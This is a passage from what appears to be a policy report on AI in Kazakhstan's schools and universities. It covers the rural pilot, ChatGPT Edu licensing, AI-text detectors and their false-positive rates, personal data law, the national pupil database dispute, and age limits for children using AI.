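The ten schools that began on September 1 are in the Pavlodar and Kyzylorda regions. Бескорсая (2026), in *Равные возможности с помощью ИИ*, gives the fullest account of the Pavlodar schools. The five schools, in the villages of Tlektes, Sychevka, Birlik, Kyzylkak and Moiseevka, have 298 pupils in grades 1–9. Only their 19 fourth-graders take part in the first stage, and the Pavlodar region plans to extend the pilot gradually to grades 5–9. If the Kyzylorda schools are similar, the whole pilot began with about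 40 children.

Small-staffed schools like these have 20 to 100 pupils and 10 to 20 teachers. They have plenty of teachers for the number of pupils but lack subject specialists.

In the pilot, teachers from Astana give live lessons from a studio at the Orleu training center. Village pupils join through the platform, and a local teacher helps them in the classroom. The lessons cover mathematics, native language, digital literacy and AI.

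In a class that combines grades 2 and 4, the local teacher could work with the second-graders while the fourth-graders follow the lesson from Astana. But the teacher is also supposed to help the fourth-graders, and the two lessons will disturb each other unless the children wear headphones. To prepare for this shared teaching, the pilot's teachers attended a five-day training camp in Astana that ended on August 25, a week before the first lesson.

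### What the platform does for a pupil

Pupils in the pilot use the National AI Education Platform, not ChatGPT Edu. The platform combines the live lessons with digital textbooks and interactive exercises. Its AI tools assess what each child knows, generate tasks at different levels and explain the material. Pupils work on the school's computers or tablets, so taking part does not depend on what their families can afford. They can also do homework in the computer room after lessons.

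According to Бескорсая, when a pupil makes a mistake, the software should identify the gap in the pupil's knowledge and go back to the small topic the pupil missed. It can also set an easier task or explain the idea another way, for example with a diagram.

Suppose a fourth-grader multiplies 304 by 6 and gets 1,804 instead of 1,824. The child probably multiplied 4 by 6 correctly, wrote down the 4 and forgot to add the carried 2. A good program would set a few short tasks on carrying rather than repeat the whole topic of multiplication. But one wrong answer is weak evidence, because the child may have pressed the wrong key. The software should set a second, similar task before it treats the error as a gap in the child's knowledge, and the teacher needs to be able to overrule it.

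Elnar Utyubaev, who runs the Pavlodar education department's information technology center, blurred the distinction between the two products by naming ChatGPT Edu among the models the project would use. Developers normally put OpenAI models inside other programs through a separate service, the API. Utyubaev may have meant that teachers would prepare materials in their own ChatGPT Edu accounts, or he may have used the name loosely for OpenAI's models. In either case, pupils without their own accounts could see text written by an OpenAI model.

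The platform is also easy to confuse with the state's gradebook system, the National Educational Platform, which *Implementation of the President's Instructions* (2026) describes as AI-powered too.

### How the ministry will judge the pilot

Astana TV reported that the developers would improve the platform using learning results and feedback from teachers and pupils. It did not mention a common test or a group of similar schools for comparison.

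Even with a good test, the first stage is too small to show much about learning. If 12 of the 19 pupils in Pavlodar region's group reached the expected level in mathematics before the pilot and 14 did afterwards, the success rate would rise from 63% to 74% because of just two children, who might have improved anyway over a school year. A group this small is better suited to finding practical faults, such as a confusing screen or an explanation that fourth-graders do not understand.

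Officials have also predicted that teachers will save time. Marabai reported an expected cut of about 30% in administrative work, and the Pavlodar forecast is a cut of up to 40%. Both predictions were made before the pilot. Бескорсая reported that a lesson plan or a set of tasks would take two or three minutes with AI, which leaves little time for checking the draft.

### From ten schools to 2,600

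The ministry planned to have 50 schools in the pilot by November 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that target. It plans to add another 300, in January 2027 according to Pokidaev or by May 2027 according to El.kz. Both dates could be right if the schools join gradually from January to May.

That would bring the total to about 350, leaving 150 of the selected schools to join later. Khassenkhanova (2026), in *AI to enter Kazakh schools from 2026 in push for digital transformation*, gave 2027 as the target for all 500, so the remaining schools could still start in the autumn of that year. Reports also differ on the pilot's length. Marabai wrote that it would run until May 2027, while Silk Way TV called it a three-year pilot. The May 2027 date may mark only the end of the first school year.

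The government wants to reach all 2,600 small-staffed schools by 2029. If the pilot covers 500 of them by the end of 2027, the government will have to add over 1,000 a year for the next two years. If only 250 of the pilot schools are small-staffed, it will have to add them even faster.

The lessons will also change as the pilot grows. With ten schools and about four fourth-graders in each, a teacher in the Astana studio has roughly 40 pupils and can call on some of them by name. At the same average, 350 small schools would have about 1,300 fourth-graders. If every school had its lesson at the same time, keeping the groups at 40 would take about 33 studio teachers for each subject, or nearly 250 for 2,600 schools. The ministry could instead spread the lessons over the day or let the groups grow. But a lesson for several hundred children is closer to a television broadcast, and the local teacher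 and the software would have to answer most of the questions.

### Internet access

School internet connections are the main practical limit on the pilot's growth. In August 2025, only 4,663 of Kazakhstan's 8,042 schools (58%) had fiber-optic cable, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's schools will launch AI education*.

Up to 450 of the 3,254 schools that were online without fiber were in villages that already had the cable and needed only the final stretch to the building. Madiyev asked the regional governments to connect them. If none of them are among the 2,010 schools Kazakhtelecom plans to connect to fiber by the end of 2026, and all the work is finished, about 800 online schools will still lack fiber, in addition to any of the 125 offline schools that still have no internet. Kazakhtelecom's target is five months later than the decree's deadline for good internet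 in the pilot schools, so any pilot school on its list could have started the pilot without fiber.

Live lessons depend on the internet connection much more than ChatGPT Edu does. A teacher can write a worksheet at home or wait until the internet improves, but if the connection fails during a live lesson, the class misses part of it. Suppose a video of acceptable quality uses 3 megabits per second. A class sharing one screen needs only that, but four children watching on separate tablets need 12 megabits per second, and 60 pupils would need 180. A shared screen therefore suits a village with a slow connection, although the children would still need their own devices for personalized tasks. Marabai reported that the project would also use recorded lessons, which a school could download overnight.

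Satellite internet covers the whole country, and high-speed internet should reach 92% of villages by 2028, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *К заседанию Правительства Республики Казахстан от 1 июля 2026 г* (2026). If small-staffed schools were spread evenly among the villages, about 210 of the 2,600 would still lack high-speed internet in 2028. The number could be higher, because the hardest villages to connect tend to be small and remote. A satellite link could serve these schools in the meantime, but only if it has enough capacity for live video and somebody pays the monthly bill.

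### Other AI products in schools

Cities could bring AI into schools without waiting for the pilot. Тихонова reported that all 227 state schools in Almaty have high-speed internet and that the city's schools have free access to 6,500 electronic textbooks that use AI. The education department counted over 200,000 AI users in the city, a figure unrelated to the 200,000 ChatGPT Edu licenses planned for educators across the country. The count is also a poor measure of how much people use these tools, since someone who made one poster in Canva could count as a user. The regional plan is supposed to give Almaty's pupils official permission to use AI at school.

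Kazinform reported that the 33 institutions using the Kazakh product WONK also included rural schools in the Turkistan and Kyzylorda regions. Its 20,000 users include parents and school administrators, so fewer than 20,000 are pupils.

At the August conference where Tokayev criticized the rollout, officials showed him WONK, an assistant for preparing lessons, which is also the main use of ChatGPT Edu. He then watched part of a grade 3 mathematics lesson that used four other products: Qalam AI, Beyim.AI, TopIQ and E-OQULYQ. *ИИ-ассистент для учителей и цифровые уроки* (Ли, 2026) covers the demonstration but gives no figures on results.

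| Product | Who uses it | Main purpose | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu | Educators | Preparing lessons and tests | 44,000 active educators in the first month |
| National AI Education Platform | Pupils and teachers in the pilot | Live lessons and personalized tasks | Ten schools in September 2026 |
| WONK | Teachers, pupils, parents and administrators | Tutoring, lesson preparation and timetables | 33 institutions and about 20,000 people in June 2026 |
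| Gemini, NotebookLM, Canva and others | Teachers, pupils and others in Almaty | General AI and design work | Over 200,000 people in July 2026 |
| AI-mektep | Pupils | Online learning with AI tools | First used in one rural school |

Baitursynuly University developed AI-mektep under a state program called AI-Sana. The platform's first users were pupils at a secondary school that the university mentors in the Mendykara district, according to the university's news page *Surgery of the Future*. The state is therefore supporting at least two AI learning platforms that started in rural schools. Competition could show which one teaches better if both developers use the same test instead of choosing their own measures of success.

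School No. 101 in Astana uses AI to analyze classroom video, sound and pupils' work on tablets and give teachers feedback on learning, Marabai reported. The school has also tested a camera system that detects possible bullying and sends an eight-second clip to the staff responsible for discipline. The school says this lets staff step in faster, but Marabai did not report how many alerts were false. Eight seconds may also be too short to tell a fight from a game, so staff would need to find out what happened before and after the clip.

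## Universities and the rules on student work

University teachers in Kazakhstan have access to ChatGPT Edu, but most of their students probably do not. Students can still use free chatbots, and by the spring of 2026 they routinely wrote coursework and dissertations with AI, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Education*. Universities therefore need rules on student work even if students have no ChatGPT Edu accounts.

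### Who has an account

The evidence of access to ChatGPT Edu is strongest for teachers, who share the universities' 62,800 licenses with administrative staff. Astana TV's headline about President Tokayev's November speech referred to access for "all universities", but the article by Гринько mentions only teachers.

The original plan included some students. In November 2025 science minister Sayasat Nurbek spoke at Maqsut Narikbayev University in Astana about a pilot planned for the following year, which would cover 40,000 educators and several thousand students at universities and colleges, according to MNU (2025). The January allocation left students out, but the June statement reported by Forbes.kz included them again.

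One explanation is that a few thousand of the universities' 62,800 licenses went to students. For example, 3,000 student accounts would be less than 5% of that total, and Tokayev could easily have left such a small group out of a speech. The ministry could settle the question by publishing separate counts of staff and student accounts.

Universities have published more about their plans for ChatGPT Edu than about how they use it. MNU expected its teachers, students and staff to use it in teaching, research and administration. The International Educational Corporation, which hosted the June seminar for 98 universities, said participants discussed preparing teaching materials, analyzing students' results, improving feedback and automating office work. Neither MNU nor the corporation gave a number of users or an example of a course that had changed.

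### What students may do with AI

The Ministry of Science and Higher Education has rejected a complete ban on generative AI. It accepts students' use of AI if they are open about it and follow academic integrity rules, The Times of Central Asia reported. A ban would also be hard to reconcile with what universities teach, since 95 of them introduced AI courses in 2025 (Mustafina, Bykov and colleagues, *AI in Kazakhstan education system*). In May 2026 the acting science minister strengthened the requirements on digital literacy and AI use in the state standards for higher education (Kazinform, *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, 2026). MNU and its partners plan to build an AI model that helps prepare legal documents, so MNU's law students may well use such tools at work.

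The ministry explained in Tengrinews.kz's *Diploma Thesis and ChatGPT* (2026) that the national AI law sets out general principles of transparency and responsibility, while each university writes its own detailed rules. It added that students are liable for violating academic integrity, not simply for using AI, and that AI use alone does not automatically justify annulling a diploma. There are no national statistics on how many works universities have annulled because of AI.

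A stricter national rule allows doctoral students to use AI only to collect and analyze data, and requires them to formulate their results, conclusions and recommendations themselves. Read literally, the rule would forbid them from asking ChatGPT to correct the grammar in a finished chapter, although that affects the research much less than letting it analyze the data. The ministry could clarify whether language editing is allowed.

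Some universities began writing guidance early. Nazarbayev University (2024) published principles and recommended practices for using AI in teaching and learning, which its Academic Council had approved. On January 9, 2024, the council of the Academic Integrity League approved the League's *Guide on the Use of AI in Academic Activities* (2024), which the League recommends to universities but does not require them to follow.

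The separate Inter-University Standard for the Use of AI, also adopted in 2024, is meant to give universities a common approach. An association based at the International University of Information Technologies (IITU) in Almaty prepared an expanded second edition. A council of the science ministry approved it on June 25, 2026, according to IITU's *REMC of the MSHE RK Approved the Second Edition of the Interuniversity* (2026). The announcement describes the standard as setting common terms and general provisions but does not list what students may or may not do.

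Akkyz Mustafina, the IITU vice-rector who presented the second edition to the council, is also the lead author of *AI in Kazakhstan education system*. That paper describes an ethical standard, recommended to educational organizations, under which people who use AI disclose the tool, its version and the nature of the changes it made. The second edition may differ from that standard, but the paper gives some idea of the approach. Mustafina and colleagues also state in the paper that they used GPT-5 to check grammar and spelling, then reviewed the text and took full responsibility for it.

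Other universities still lacked specific rules on AI in the spring of 2026. The Times of Central Asia found no mention of AI, neural networks or text generation in documents from Yessenov University and Narxoz University. Without a specific rule, each lecturer has to decide whether AI use counts as plagiarism or unauthorized help. One lecturer might accept an AI-edited essay that another would report as misconduct, and the student would have no rule to check beforehand.

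### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Developers typically train one on many texts labeled as written by people or by language models, so that it learns patterns that distinguish the two. For example, language models favor probable words, so their text tends to contain fewer surprising words than a person's. The detector combines such signals into a score, and the university or the supplier sets the score above which the software flags a text.

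The method can wrongly flag honest work as AI-written because people also write predictable sentences. Many honest theses contain some version of "the purpose of this study is to examine", and their descriptions of methods follow a standard form. Students writing in a second language may rely on common phrases to avoid mistakes. A detector can also miss AI text that a student has partly rewritten.

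If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of 2,000 honest theses, it would cast suspicion on 40 innocent students. The first row of the table adds some AI-written theses and assumes the detector catches 80% of them. The second row shows the results with fewer AI-written theses, and the third shows a stricter setting that flags only 0.2% of honest theses but catches only 40% of AI-written ones.

| Assumed cohort and setting | Honest theses flagged | AI-written theses flagged | Honest share of all flagged theses |
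|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 honest, 200 AI-written | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 2,000 honest, 40 AI-written | 40 | 32 | 56% |
| 2,000 honest, 200 AI-written, stricter setting | 4 | 80 | 5% |

The same detector's flags can therefore be mostly correct in one department and mostly wrong in another, depending on how common cheating is. The stricter setting would wrongly flag fewer honest students, but it would miss 120 of the 200 AI-written theses.

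Testing all coursework would produce more false flags. If a student submitted 30 honest essays over four years and each had an independent 2% chance of a false flag, the student would have a 45% chance of at least one. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A student with a formulaic style might trigger the detector repeatedly, and a disciplinary committee could mistake those flags for stronger evidence.

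A university could estimate the detector's false-positive rate with little effort by running it on theses defended before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, since nearly every flag would be an error. It should test Kazakh, Russian and English theses separately, because a detector trained on little Kazakh text may perform worse in that language. The supplier would have to confirm that it had not trained the detector on the same theses, because that would make the estimated rate too low.

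### What universities bought, and what a flag can prove

The company Antiplagiat.Kazakhstan released an AI-text detector in the spring of 2025, and state and national universities began buying it on a large scale. The Times of Central Asia found a contract worth about $27,000 at Kazakh National Medical University and several purchases totaling about $19,000 at Toraighyrov University.

Most of the contracts went to a single supplier without competition. A competitive tender would have let universities ask several companies to run the same theses and compare their error rates before buying.

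The Times of Central Asia quotes the Ministry of Education as saying that AI detectors cannot provide indisputable proof of misconduct and that AI requires "an improvement of assessment systems". The newspaper may have meant the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, which oversees universities, but the two ministries' positions are compatible.

Even a perfect detector would not settle most cases, because it could show only that AI wrote a paragraph. To determine whether the lecturer had allowed this and whether the student had disclosed it, a committee needs the assignment's rules and the student's statement. Earlier drafts and research notes can also help an innocent student show how the work developed, if the university tells students in advance to keep them.

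### The 75% threshold at Al-Farabi University

Al-Farabi Kazakh National University in Almaty regulates AI use in its academic policy for 2025–26 but still requires diploma theses to be at least 75% original. The Times of Central Asia calls this a legal contradiction. The severity of the conflict depends on how the software used to check theses measures originality.

An ordinary plagiarism checker compares a thesis with a database of existing texts and calculates the share that does not match, which is counted as original. A 20,000-word thesis that must be 75% original can contain up to 5,000 matching words. A chatbot usually composes new sentences, so a student could generate the whole thesis and still score 95%. A law student who wrote every argument without help but quoted 5,500 words of legislation would score 72.5% and fail, unless the checker excluded quotations.

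The university could instead count AI-written text as unoriginal. The threshold would then catch the generated thesis, if the detector recognized it. But a thesis with 6,000 words of permitted, disclosed AI text would also fail, because it could score at most 70%. Students might then be tempted to hide their AI use or rewrite the passages until the detector no longer recognized them.

The two rules can coexist if the threshold applies only to copying. The checker would show which passages match other texts, an examiner would decide whether they were properly quoted, and the student would declare any AI use separately. A single percentage is convenient for administrators but doesn't measure how much of the thinking was the student's own.

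### Detection or different assessment

Detectors are attractive because they are quick. A department with 2,000 theses cannot investigate each one thoroughly, and if it checks none, honest students compete for grades with people who submitted a chatbot's work. The prospect of a check may also deter some cheating. A university can get these benefits without treating a flag as proof, by using it only to decide whom to question further.

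Like schoolteachers, who struggle to tell whether a pupil used AI, lecturers also need a way to find out what students can do without it. Diploma students in Kazakhstan normally defend their theses before a commission, so universities could start by changing the questions it asks. The commission could ask a student why they chose a method, what result would have changed their conclusion, or how they would respond if a key source proved wrong. A student who used AI, with permission, to analyze a survey should still be able to explain the analysis.

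Asking each of 2,000 students questions for an extra ten minutes would take about 333 hours, or 1,000 hours of staff time with three examiners. Limiting the extra questions to the 200 theses flagged in the table's first row would cut this to 100 hours, but would leave out the 40 AI-written theses that the detector missed. Adding a random sample of unflagged theses would give every student a reason to prepare and help the university estimate how many AI-written theses the detector misses.

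Oral questioning can also be unfair. A student who understands the work may answer badly because of nerves, and a confident student may memorize explanations from a chatbot. Examiners could reduce the problem by agreeing on marking criteria beforehand and letting students answer in writing if they have difficulty speaking.

Supervised work offers another check. An economics student could write the thesis at home, then spend an hour in a monitored room applying the same method to a small new data set without AI. A large gap in quality between the two would justify asking how the student wrote the thesis. The exercise could not replace the thesis, because an hour is too short to develop a research question or collect data.

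The ethical standard that Mustafina and colleagues describe would limit AI in final assessments, except when it assists students with special needs. Without that exception, a ban in supervised exams could remove software that a disabled student needs to read or write. Their paper draws on policy review and case studies, and does not compare students' results under different kinds of exam. A university could make that comparison by randomly assigning some course groups to an oral or supervised component and the rest to the usual written assignment. It could then give all the groups the same test a few months later to see which had learned more, and record how many staff hours each format took.

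## Personal data and age limits

When a teacher asks ChatGPT Edu for comments on a pupil's essay, the essay goes to an American company. Under Kazakh law, this may require the parents' consent. An official news agency said in February 2026 that the ChatGPT Edu workspace would comply with Kazakh data law, but no public document shows how.

### Where a pupil's essay goes

If a grade 8 teacher pastes an essay into ChatGPT with the pupil's full name at the top, adds the term's grades and asks for written feedback, OpenAI receives all of it. The model's answer is also information about the pupil, for example that they read slowly or argue poorly. An essay about family life can reveal much more, such as a parent's illness.

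OpenAI (2026) promises to encrypt education customers' data in transit and in storage. This protects the data from outsiders who intercept or steal it, but OpenAI's systems must decrypt it before the model can process it.

Where the data is stored depends on how OpenAI set up the workspace. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions that new Edu customers can choose from at no extra cost: Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kazakhstan is not on the list, and the announcements of its program do not name a region. A workspace owner or administrator can see the region in the settings, so the ministries could easily publish it.

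The model may also process the essay in a different country from where it is stored. In late 2025 the default processing location was the United States, according to *OpenAI expands data residency for enterprise customers*. Eligible institutions can now keep the model's processing in Europe, the United States or the Emirates, although only the older GPT-5.2 model is available in the Emirates. Even then, some steps, such as extracting the text from a Word file, may happen elsewhere.

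The institution decides how long to keep conversations. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer. Kazakhstan's retention setting is not public.

The institution also decides who within it has access. When a university runs its own workspace, it is clear which institution is in charge. In Kazakhstan, the owner could be a school, a ministry or Bilim Group, and parents have no way to find out which. OpenAI's subcontractors may also handle the data. In a May 2025 student data agreement, OpenAI agreed to hold them to protections at least as strict as its own (OpenAI, 2025).

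By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what Edu users enter or receive (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*). The words "by default" suggest that a customer could agree to other terms. OpenAI's contract with California State University (2026) rules out training on the university's content altogether. Kazakhstan's contract is unpublished, so it is unclear which terms apply there.

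These commitments do not cover free ChatGPT. Many Kazakh teachers who use AI probably do so outside ChatGPT Edu, so moving them to licensed accounts would better protect their pupils, even though questions about the workspace remain open.

### Consent and storage in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's main statute is *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013), which parliament has amended many times. It requires consent to process personal data, either from the person concerned or from a legal representative (usually a parent, for a child), unless another law provides an exception. A school may have a legal basis for keeping grades in its gradebook, but that does not clearly allow a teacher to send them to a foreign company.

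Under the version of the law in force from January 18, 2026, a consent form must name the organization handling the data, list the data and give the length of the consent. It must also disclose whether the organization can pass the data to third parties or send them abroad. A general form that parents signed on enrollment might therefore not cover ChatGPT Edu. Parents must give consent through a special state service for data held in the information systems of state bodies and state-owned organizations.

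Parents can also withdraw consent. The organization then has 15 working days (about three weeks) to stop processing the data or give reasons for refusing. The law counts storage as processing, so if OpenAI took the full 30 days to remove a deleted chat, the school could miss the deadline even if it deleted the chat at once.

The law also requires organizations to store personal data in a database inside Kazakhstan, but it does not rule out a copy abroad. In a May 2024 letter, the government's information security committee took the position that the database in Kazakhstan must be kept up to date as data is added to one abroad. A pupil's grades are probably already in a Kazakh gradebook, but the model's comments on a pupil's essay exist only in the chat until the teacher saves them at school.

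Kazakhstan's law allows personal data to be sent to countries that protect it, and to other countries in certain cases, including when the person or their representative consents. The relevant article does not list the countries that qualify, so parental consent that mentions the transfer is the safest basis, wherever OpenAI stores the data.

Teachers can avoid much of this by removing names. The June 2026 amendments list four identifiers: a person's full name, individual identification number, facial image and facial biometric template, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026). Other details can count as personal data when someone uses them together with an identifier, according to Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026). A grade beside a full name is therefore personal data, and replacing the name with "Pupil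 7" makes it much less risky.

Replacing names with numbers is not full anonymization if the teacher keeps a list matching them. A legal review on Astana Hub's website distinguishes masking, which replaces part of the real data, from anonymization, which irreversibly prevents anyone from identifying the person. In a small school, a description such as "the boy who moved here in March" may identify a child as clearly as a name. The five pilot schools in Pavlodar region, for example, have about four fourth-graders each.

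### Which data the AI law keeps out of ChatGPT

The Republic of Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on January 18, 2026. Article 17 prohibits AI systems that collect or process personal data illegally. It also requires "local" AI systems, which run entirely on their owner's infrastructure with no connection to public networks, for data to which the law restricts access. ChatGPT Edu cannot qualify as a local system because teachers use it over the internet.

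The review on Astana Hub's website gives biometric data and health information as examples of restricted data. If the category covers little else, a teacher could enter a pupil's essay or grade with the parents' consent, but not a note about a child's diagnosis.

A stricter reading is also possible. The personal data law divides personal data into only two groups, publicly available and restricted, and a pupil's grades are hardly publicly available if nobody agreed to publish them. If grades count as restricted, teachers are not allowed to enter them with pupils' names into ChatGPT Edu, even with consent.

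The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development is responsible for personal data protection and could settle the question with a short public explanation. But it also signed the memorandum with OpenAI and promotes the program, so a skeptical parent would give more weight to an independent lawyer's opinion.

The personal data law also restricts automated processing that changes a person's rights, unless the person consents or another law allows it. The Ministry of Education's requirement that teachers set the final grade helps schools comply. But if a teacher approved the model's grades without reading the work, a parent could argue that the software had made the decision.

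Kazakhstan's Digital Code took effect on July 12, 2026, according to Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan*. In cases set by law, someone affected by a fully automated decision can ask for the main factors behind it and for a human review. People can also ask an organization to delete their data, unless it needs the data for purposes such as state functions or public services. A parent could probably not have a grade erased from the official record, but could ask the school to delete the copy in a teacher's ChatGPT conversation.

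### The promise that the workspace complies

Inform.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes the First Central Asian Country to Introduce ChatGPT Edu in Education* (February 2026) contains the clearest public promise that institutions would get a secure workspace compliant with Kazakh law on information security and personal data. The article cites no contract, audit or legal opinion and does not explain how the workspace would meet the storage rule.

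The promise also came before the Digital Code and the June amendments took effect, so even if lawyers checked the arrangement in February, they would need to check it again. Some requirements look easy to meet. For example, new rules from July 2026 require restricted data to be encrypted in transmission and storage, and OpenAI already does both.

To make the workspace compliant, schools could collect parents' consent and keep matching records in Kazakhstan, or the ministry could forbid teachers to enter pupils' personal data. A ban is cheaper and easier to explain, but it would make the tool less convenient for marking and would not cover the teachers' own account data.

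OpenAI's May 2025 American agreement makes the customer responsible for informing people and obtaining any consent the law requires. If Kazakhstan's contract is similar, the school or the ministry is responsible for this, rather than OpenAI.

The organization responsible must also notify the AI ministry when it starts processing data, but only if the law classes it as large. The notice must disclose the database's location and any transfer abroad. Since August 25, 2026, the law has classed an organization as small if it handles data on up to 10,000 people, medium up to 500,000 and large above that. Handling restricted data moves it up one class.

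A school with 900 pupils would be a small operator, or a medium one if it also held health data, so it would not have to notify anyone. A single operator with data on all 165,000 license holders would be medium, or large if the workspace also contained restricted data. Whether the government is formally told where the data go may therefore depend on whether the country has one workspace or many.

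Parents might also struggle to find out who is liable for a data leak. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, criticize the AI law for not clearly separating the roles of foreign suppliers such as OpenAI, local integrators and the Kazakh owners of AI systems. For ChatGPT Edu, the three parties would be OpenAI, Bilim Group and whichever institution controls the workspace.

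Clear rules for staff would prevent some of these problems. Carnegie Mellon University's user agreement for ChatGPT Edu, for example, permits some student records but prohibits medical data protected by US law. A Kazakh version could fit on one page. Staff would leave out full names, identification numbers, photographs and health information, and delete each chat when the work is finished.

### The dispute over the National Educational Platform

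Kazakhstan holds much more pupil data in its National Educational Database, on which Kazakhtelecom has built the National Educational Platform (OQU). Киселёв, who investigated the database for the news site Time.kz in November 2026, counted about 70 connections between it and other state systems. By his account, a child's record can include an identity photograph, relatives, address, vaccinations and disability status, as well as registration with psychiatric, addiction or tuberculosis services. The Ministry of Education confirmed some of the connections, including those with the health and social protection authorities.

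In January 2025 the state placed the database under Kazakhtelecom's trust management for five years without a tender. The company runs the database, but the state still owns it. Kazakhtelecom applied on January 9, and the parties signed the contract on January 24.

Kazakhtelecom charges each school or college 375,000 tenge a month, plus a one-time connection fee that its price list does not state. Киселёв calculated that the monthly fees would total 39.6 billion tenge a year (roughly $89 million) if all 8,048 schools and 763 colleges joined. The regions have not agreed to pay this projected amount.

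Kazakhtelecom said that it processes the data with parents' consent and invests its own money in the platform. It called its earnings a commercial secret. Asked whether it may sell access to the database, it cited a confidential clause in the contract. It also described the platform as part of the state database, and Kiselyov objected that the state was therefore paying for access to its own property.

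The Ministry of Education said Kazakhtelecom is responsible for modernizing the database, while the ministry's own company, Taldau, maintains it with public money. Kazakhtelecom's monthly price also includes maintenance, so Киселёв suspects the state would pay for it twice. The two companies may maintain different parts of the system, but the public cannot check this while the terms are secret. The AI ministry, which oversees the security of state systems, referred his questions to the Ministry of Education.

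Киселёв also found that OQU's security test was planned for May 2029, although families had already used the platform to enroll first-graders in the summer of 2026. An approval from 2022 covers the old database, but Kazakhtelecom is rebuilding the system. The law requires such systems to pass testing before they go into use, and this one holds some of the most sensitive information about children, so he is right to object if the new version has not passed its own test.

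The monthly price also covers a system for detecting suicidal intentions, violence and bullying. It could help a psychologist reach a child in time, but a false entry could affect a child for years. Kazakhtelecom does not explain in its presentation whether a person or an algorithm makes the entries, or who can see them later.

There is no documented link between this database and ChatGPT Edu. Kazakhtelecom signed the memorandum with OpenAI, but that does not show that OpenAI received any pupil records. A teacher could still copy information from the database into ChatGPT Edu by hand, and a rule against entering names would help prevent this.

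### How old should a pupil be?

Neither the May 2026 decree nor the AI law sets a minimum age for using AI, though the law does prohibit systems that exploit a person's age-related vulnerability to cause harm.

| Source | Age rule |
|---|---|
| May 2026 decree and AI law | No minimum age |
| UNESCO recommendation | At least 13 for independent use of generative AI |
| OpenAI's consumer terms | At least 13, with a parent's permission until 18 |
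| OpenAI's student data agreement of December 2025 | Parental consent for all minors |

The Times of Central Asia suggested in August 2026 that the national standards might need to settle the question of age limits. The Ministry of Education approved its standard the following month, but it is unclear whether it sets one.

OpenAI's consent rule would also matter if Kazakhstan extended ChatGPT Edu to pupils. In the December agreement, OpenAI (2025) required customers to keep minors off its services unless a parent or guardian consented. A pilot in a Kazakh high school would probably need a similar permission form, even for 17-year-olds.

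In August 2026 OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17, according to Astana TV's *OpenAI компаниясы жасөспірімдерге арналған ChatGPT-ді іске қоспақ* (2026). It has stronger protection against sexual content and material about self-harm. It is supposed to guide pupils through homework instead of immediately giving the answer. Parents can set quiet hours and receive safety notifications, but only if both they and the teenager agree to turn on parental controls.

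ChatGPT is supposed to move users to this version automatically if it detects that they are under 18. The detection may sometimes be wrong, so a 15-year-old who writes like an adult could keep the ordinary version, and an adult who writes simply could be moved to the teenage one.

One argument for a minimum age is that a ten-year-old knows less than a teenager and so is less likely to notice a chatbot's mistakes. Young children may also tell it their address or family problems without thinking about who stores the conversation. A national age limit would save principals at over 8,000 schools from each having to set their own.

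However, age limits are hard to enforce. A child can enter a false birth date. Stricter checks might require an identity document or a face scan, which would mean collecting more sensitive data from the children the rule is meant to protect. Pupils could also keep using free chatbots at home, where they may have nobody to teach them to check the answers.

The minimum age of 13 is partly a legal convention. US law requires a parent's consent before commercial online services collect personal data from children under 13, and many companies have adopted that age worldwide. Children's ability to judge a chatbot's answers develops gradually. In a Kazakh grade 7 class, some pupils would meet the age limit and others would not.

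A strict limit would also clash with the new curriculum, which introduces prompt writing in grades 5–9. Most fifth-graders are 10 or 11. The pilot in small rural schools starts in fourth grade, though pupils there use the National AI Education Platform with a teacher present. UNESCO's recommendation concerns independent use, so it does not rule out lessons like these.

Norway has taken a more cautious course and restricted AI in schools, though its decision is not in itself evidence that AI harms pupils. The effect of a similar restriction in Kazakhstan would depend on whether it covered only children's own accounts or all use in lessons. A restriction on all use would prevent schools from teaching the new prompt-writing goals with a live chatbot at the affected ages.

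Kazakhstan could let pupils under 13 use the chatbot only as a class, with the teacher operating it on a shared screen while pupils suggest prompts and check the answers. From 13, pupils could use school-managed accounts if their parents agreed. Fifth-graders could still learn, without opening accounts, why a vague question gets a vague answer.

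## Effects on teachers' time and pupils' learning

Kazakhstan's officials promise that ChatGPT Edu will reduce teachers' routine work and improve pupils' learning. There appears to be no published evaluation of either effect in Kazakhstan, so the best evidence comes from trials abroad. Most of these trials tested older models in English, and in nearly all of those that measured learning, students used the chatbot themselves.

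### Evidence from Kazakhstan

When the government announced the memorandum, it said on gov.kz that ChatGPT Edu could save teachers time by removing administrative tasks. Education minister Suleimenova told The Astana Times in January 2026 that AI should take on teachers' "non-core tasks". Both statements were hopes, since the rollout had barely begun.

In May, OpenAI reported that over 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed AI-readiness training and that 9 in 10 of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work. It did not publish how many people it surveyed or how it chose them. A teacher may find the tool useful without saving any time, for example by making better worksheets in the same time.

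On April 17 the Ministry of Science and Higher Education began a program in which teachers and researchers learn to build their own assistants in ChatGPT Edu. The minister said the effect on the quality of learning would be measured and that the ministry would revise teaching methods based on the results, according to El.kz's *Teachers lose effectiveness when ignore AI, Kazakh Ministry of Science*. To show an effect, the ministry would need to compare courses that use the assistants with similar courses that don't.

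*Stakeholders' perception of AI use in Kazakhstan's secondary schools* (Medeuov, Mukhametkaliyev and Tulekbayeva, 2026), a Nazarbayev University thesis based on opinions, found a gap between national AI policy and what schools do. It was not designed to measure teachers' hours or pupils' test scores.

### Two trials of lesson planning in England

The strongest evidence on teachers' time comes from two randomized trials in England, commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools. Researchers in such trials choose at random who gets a tool, so the groups differ only by chance at the start, and a clear difference at the end is probably due to the tool.

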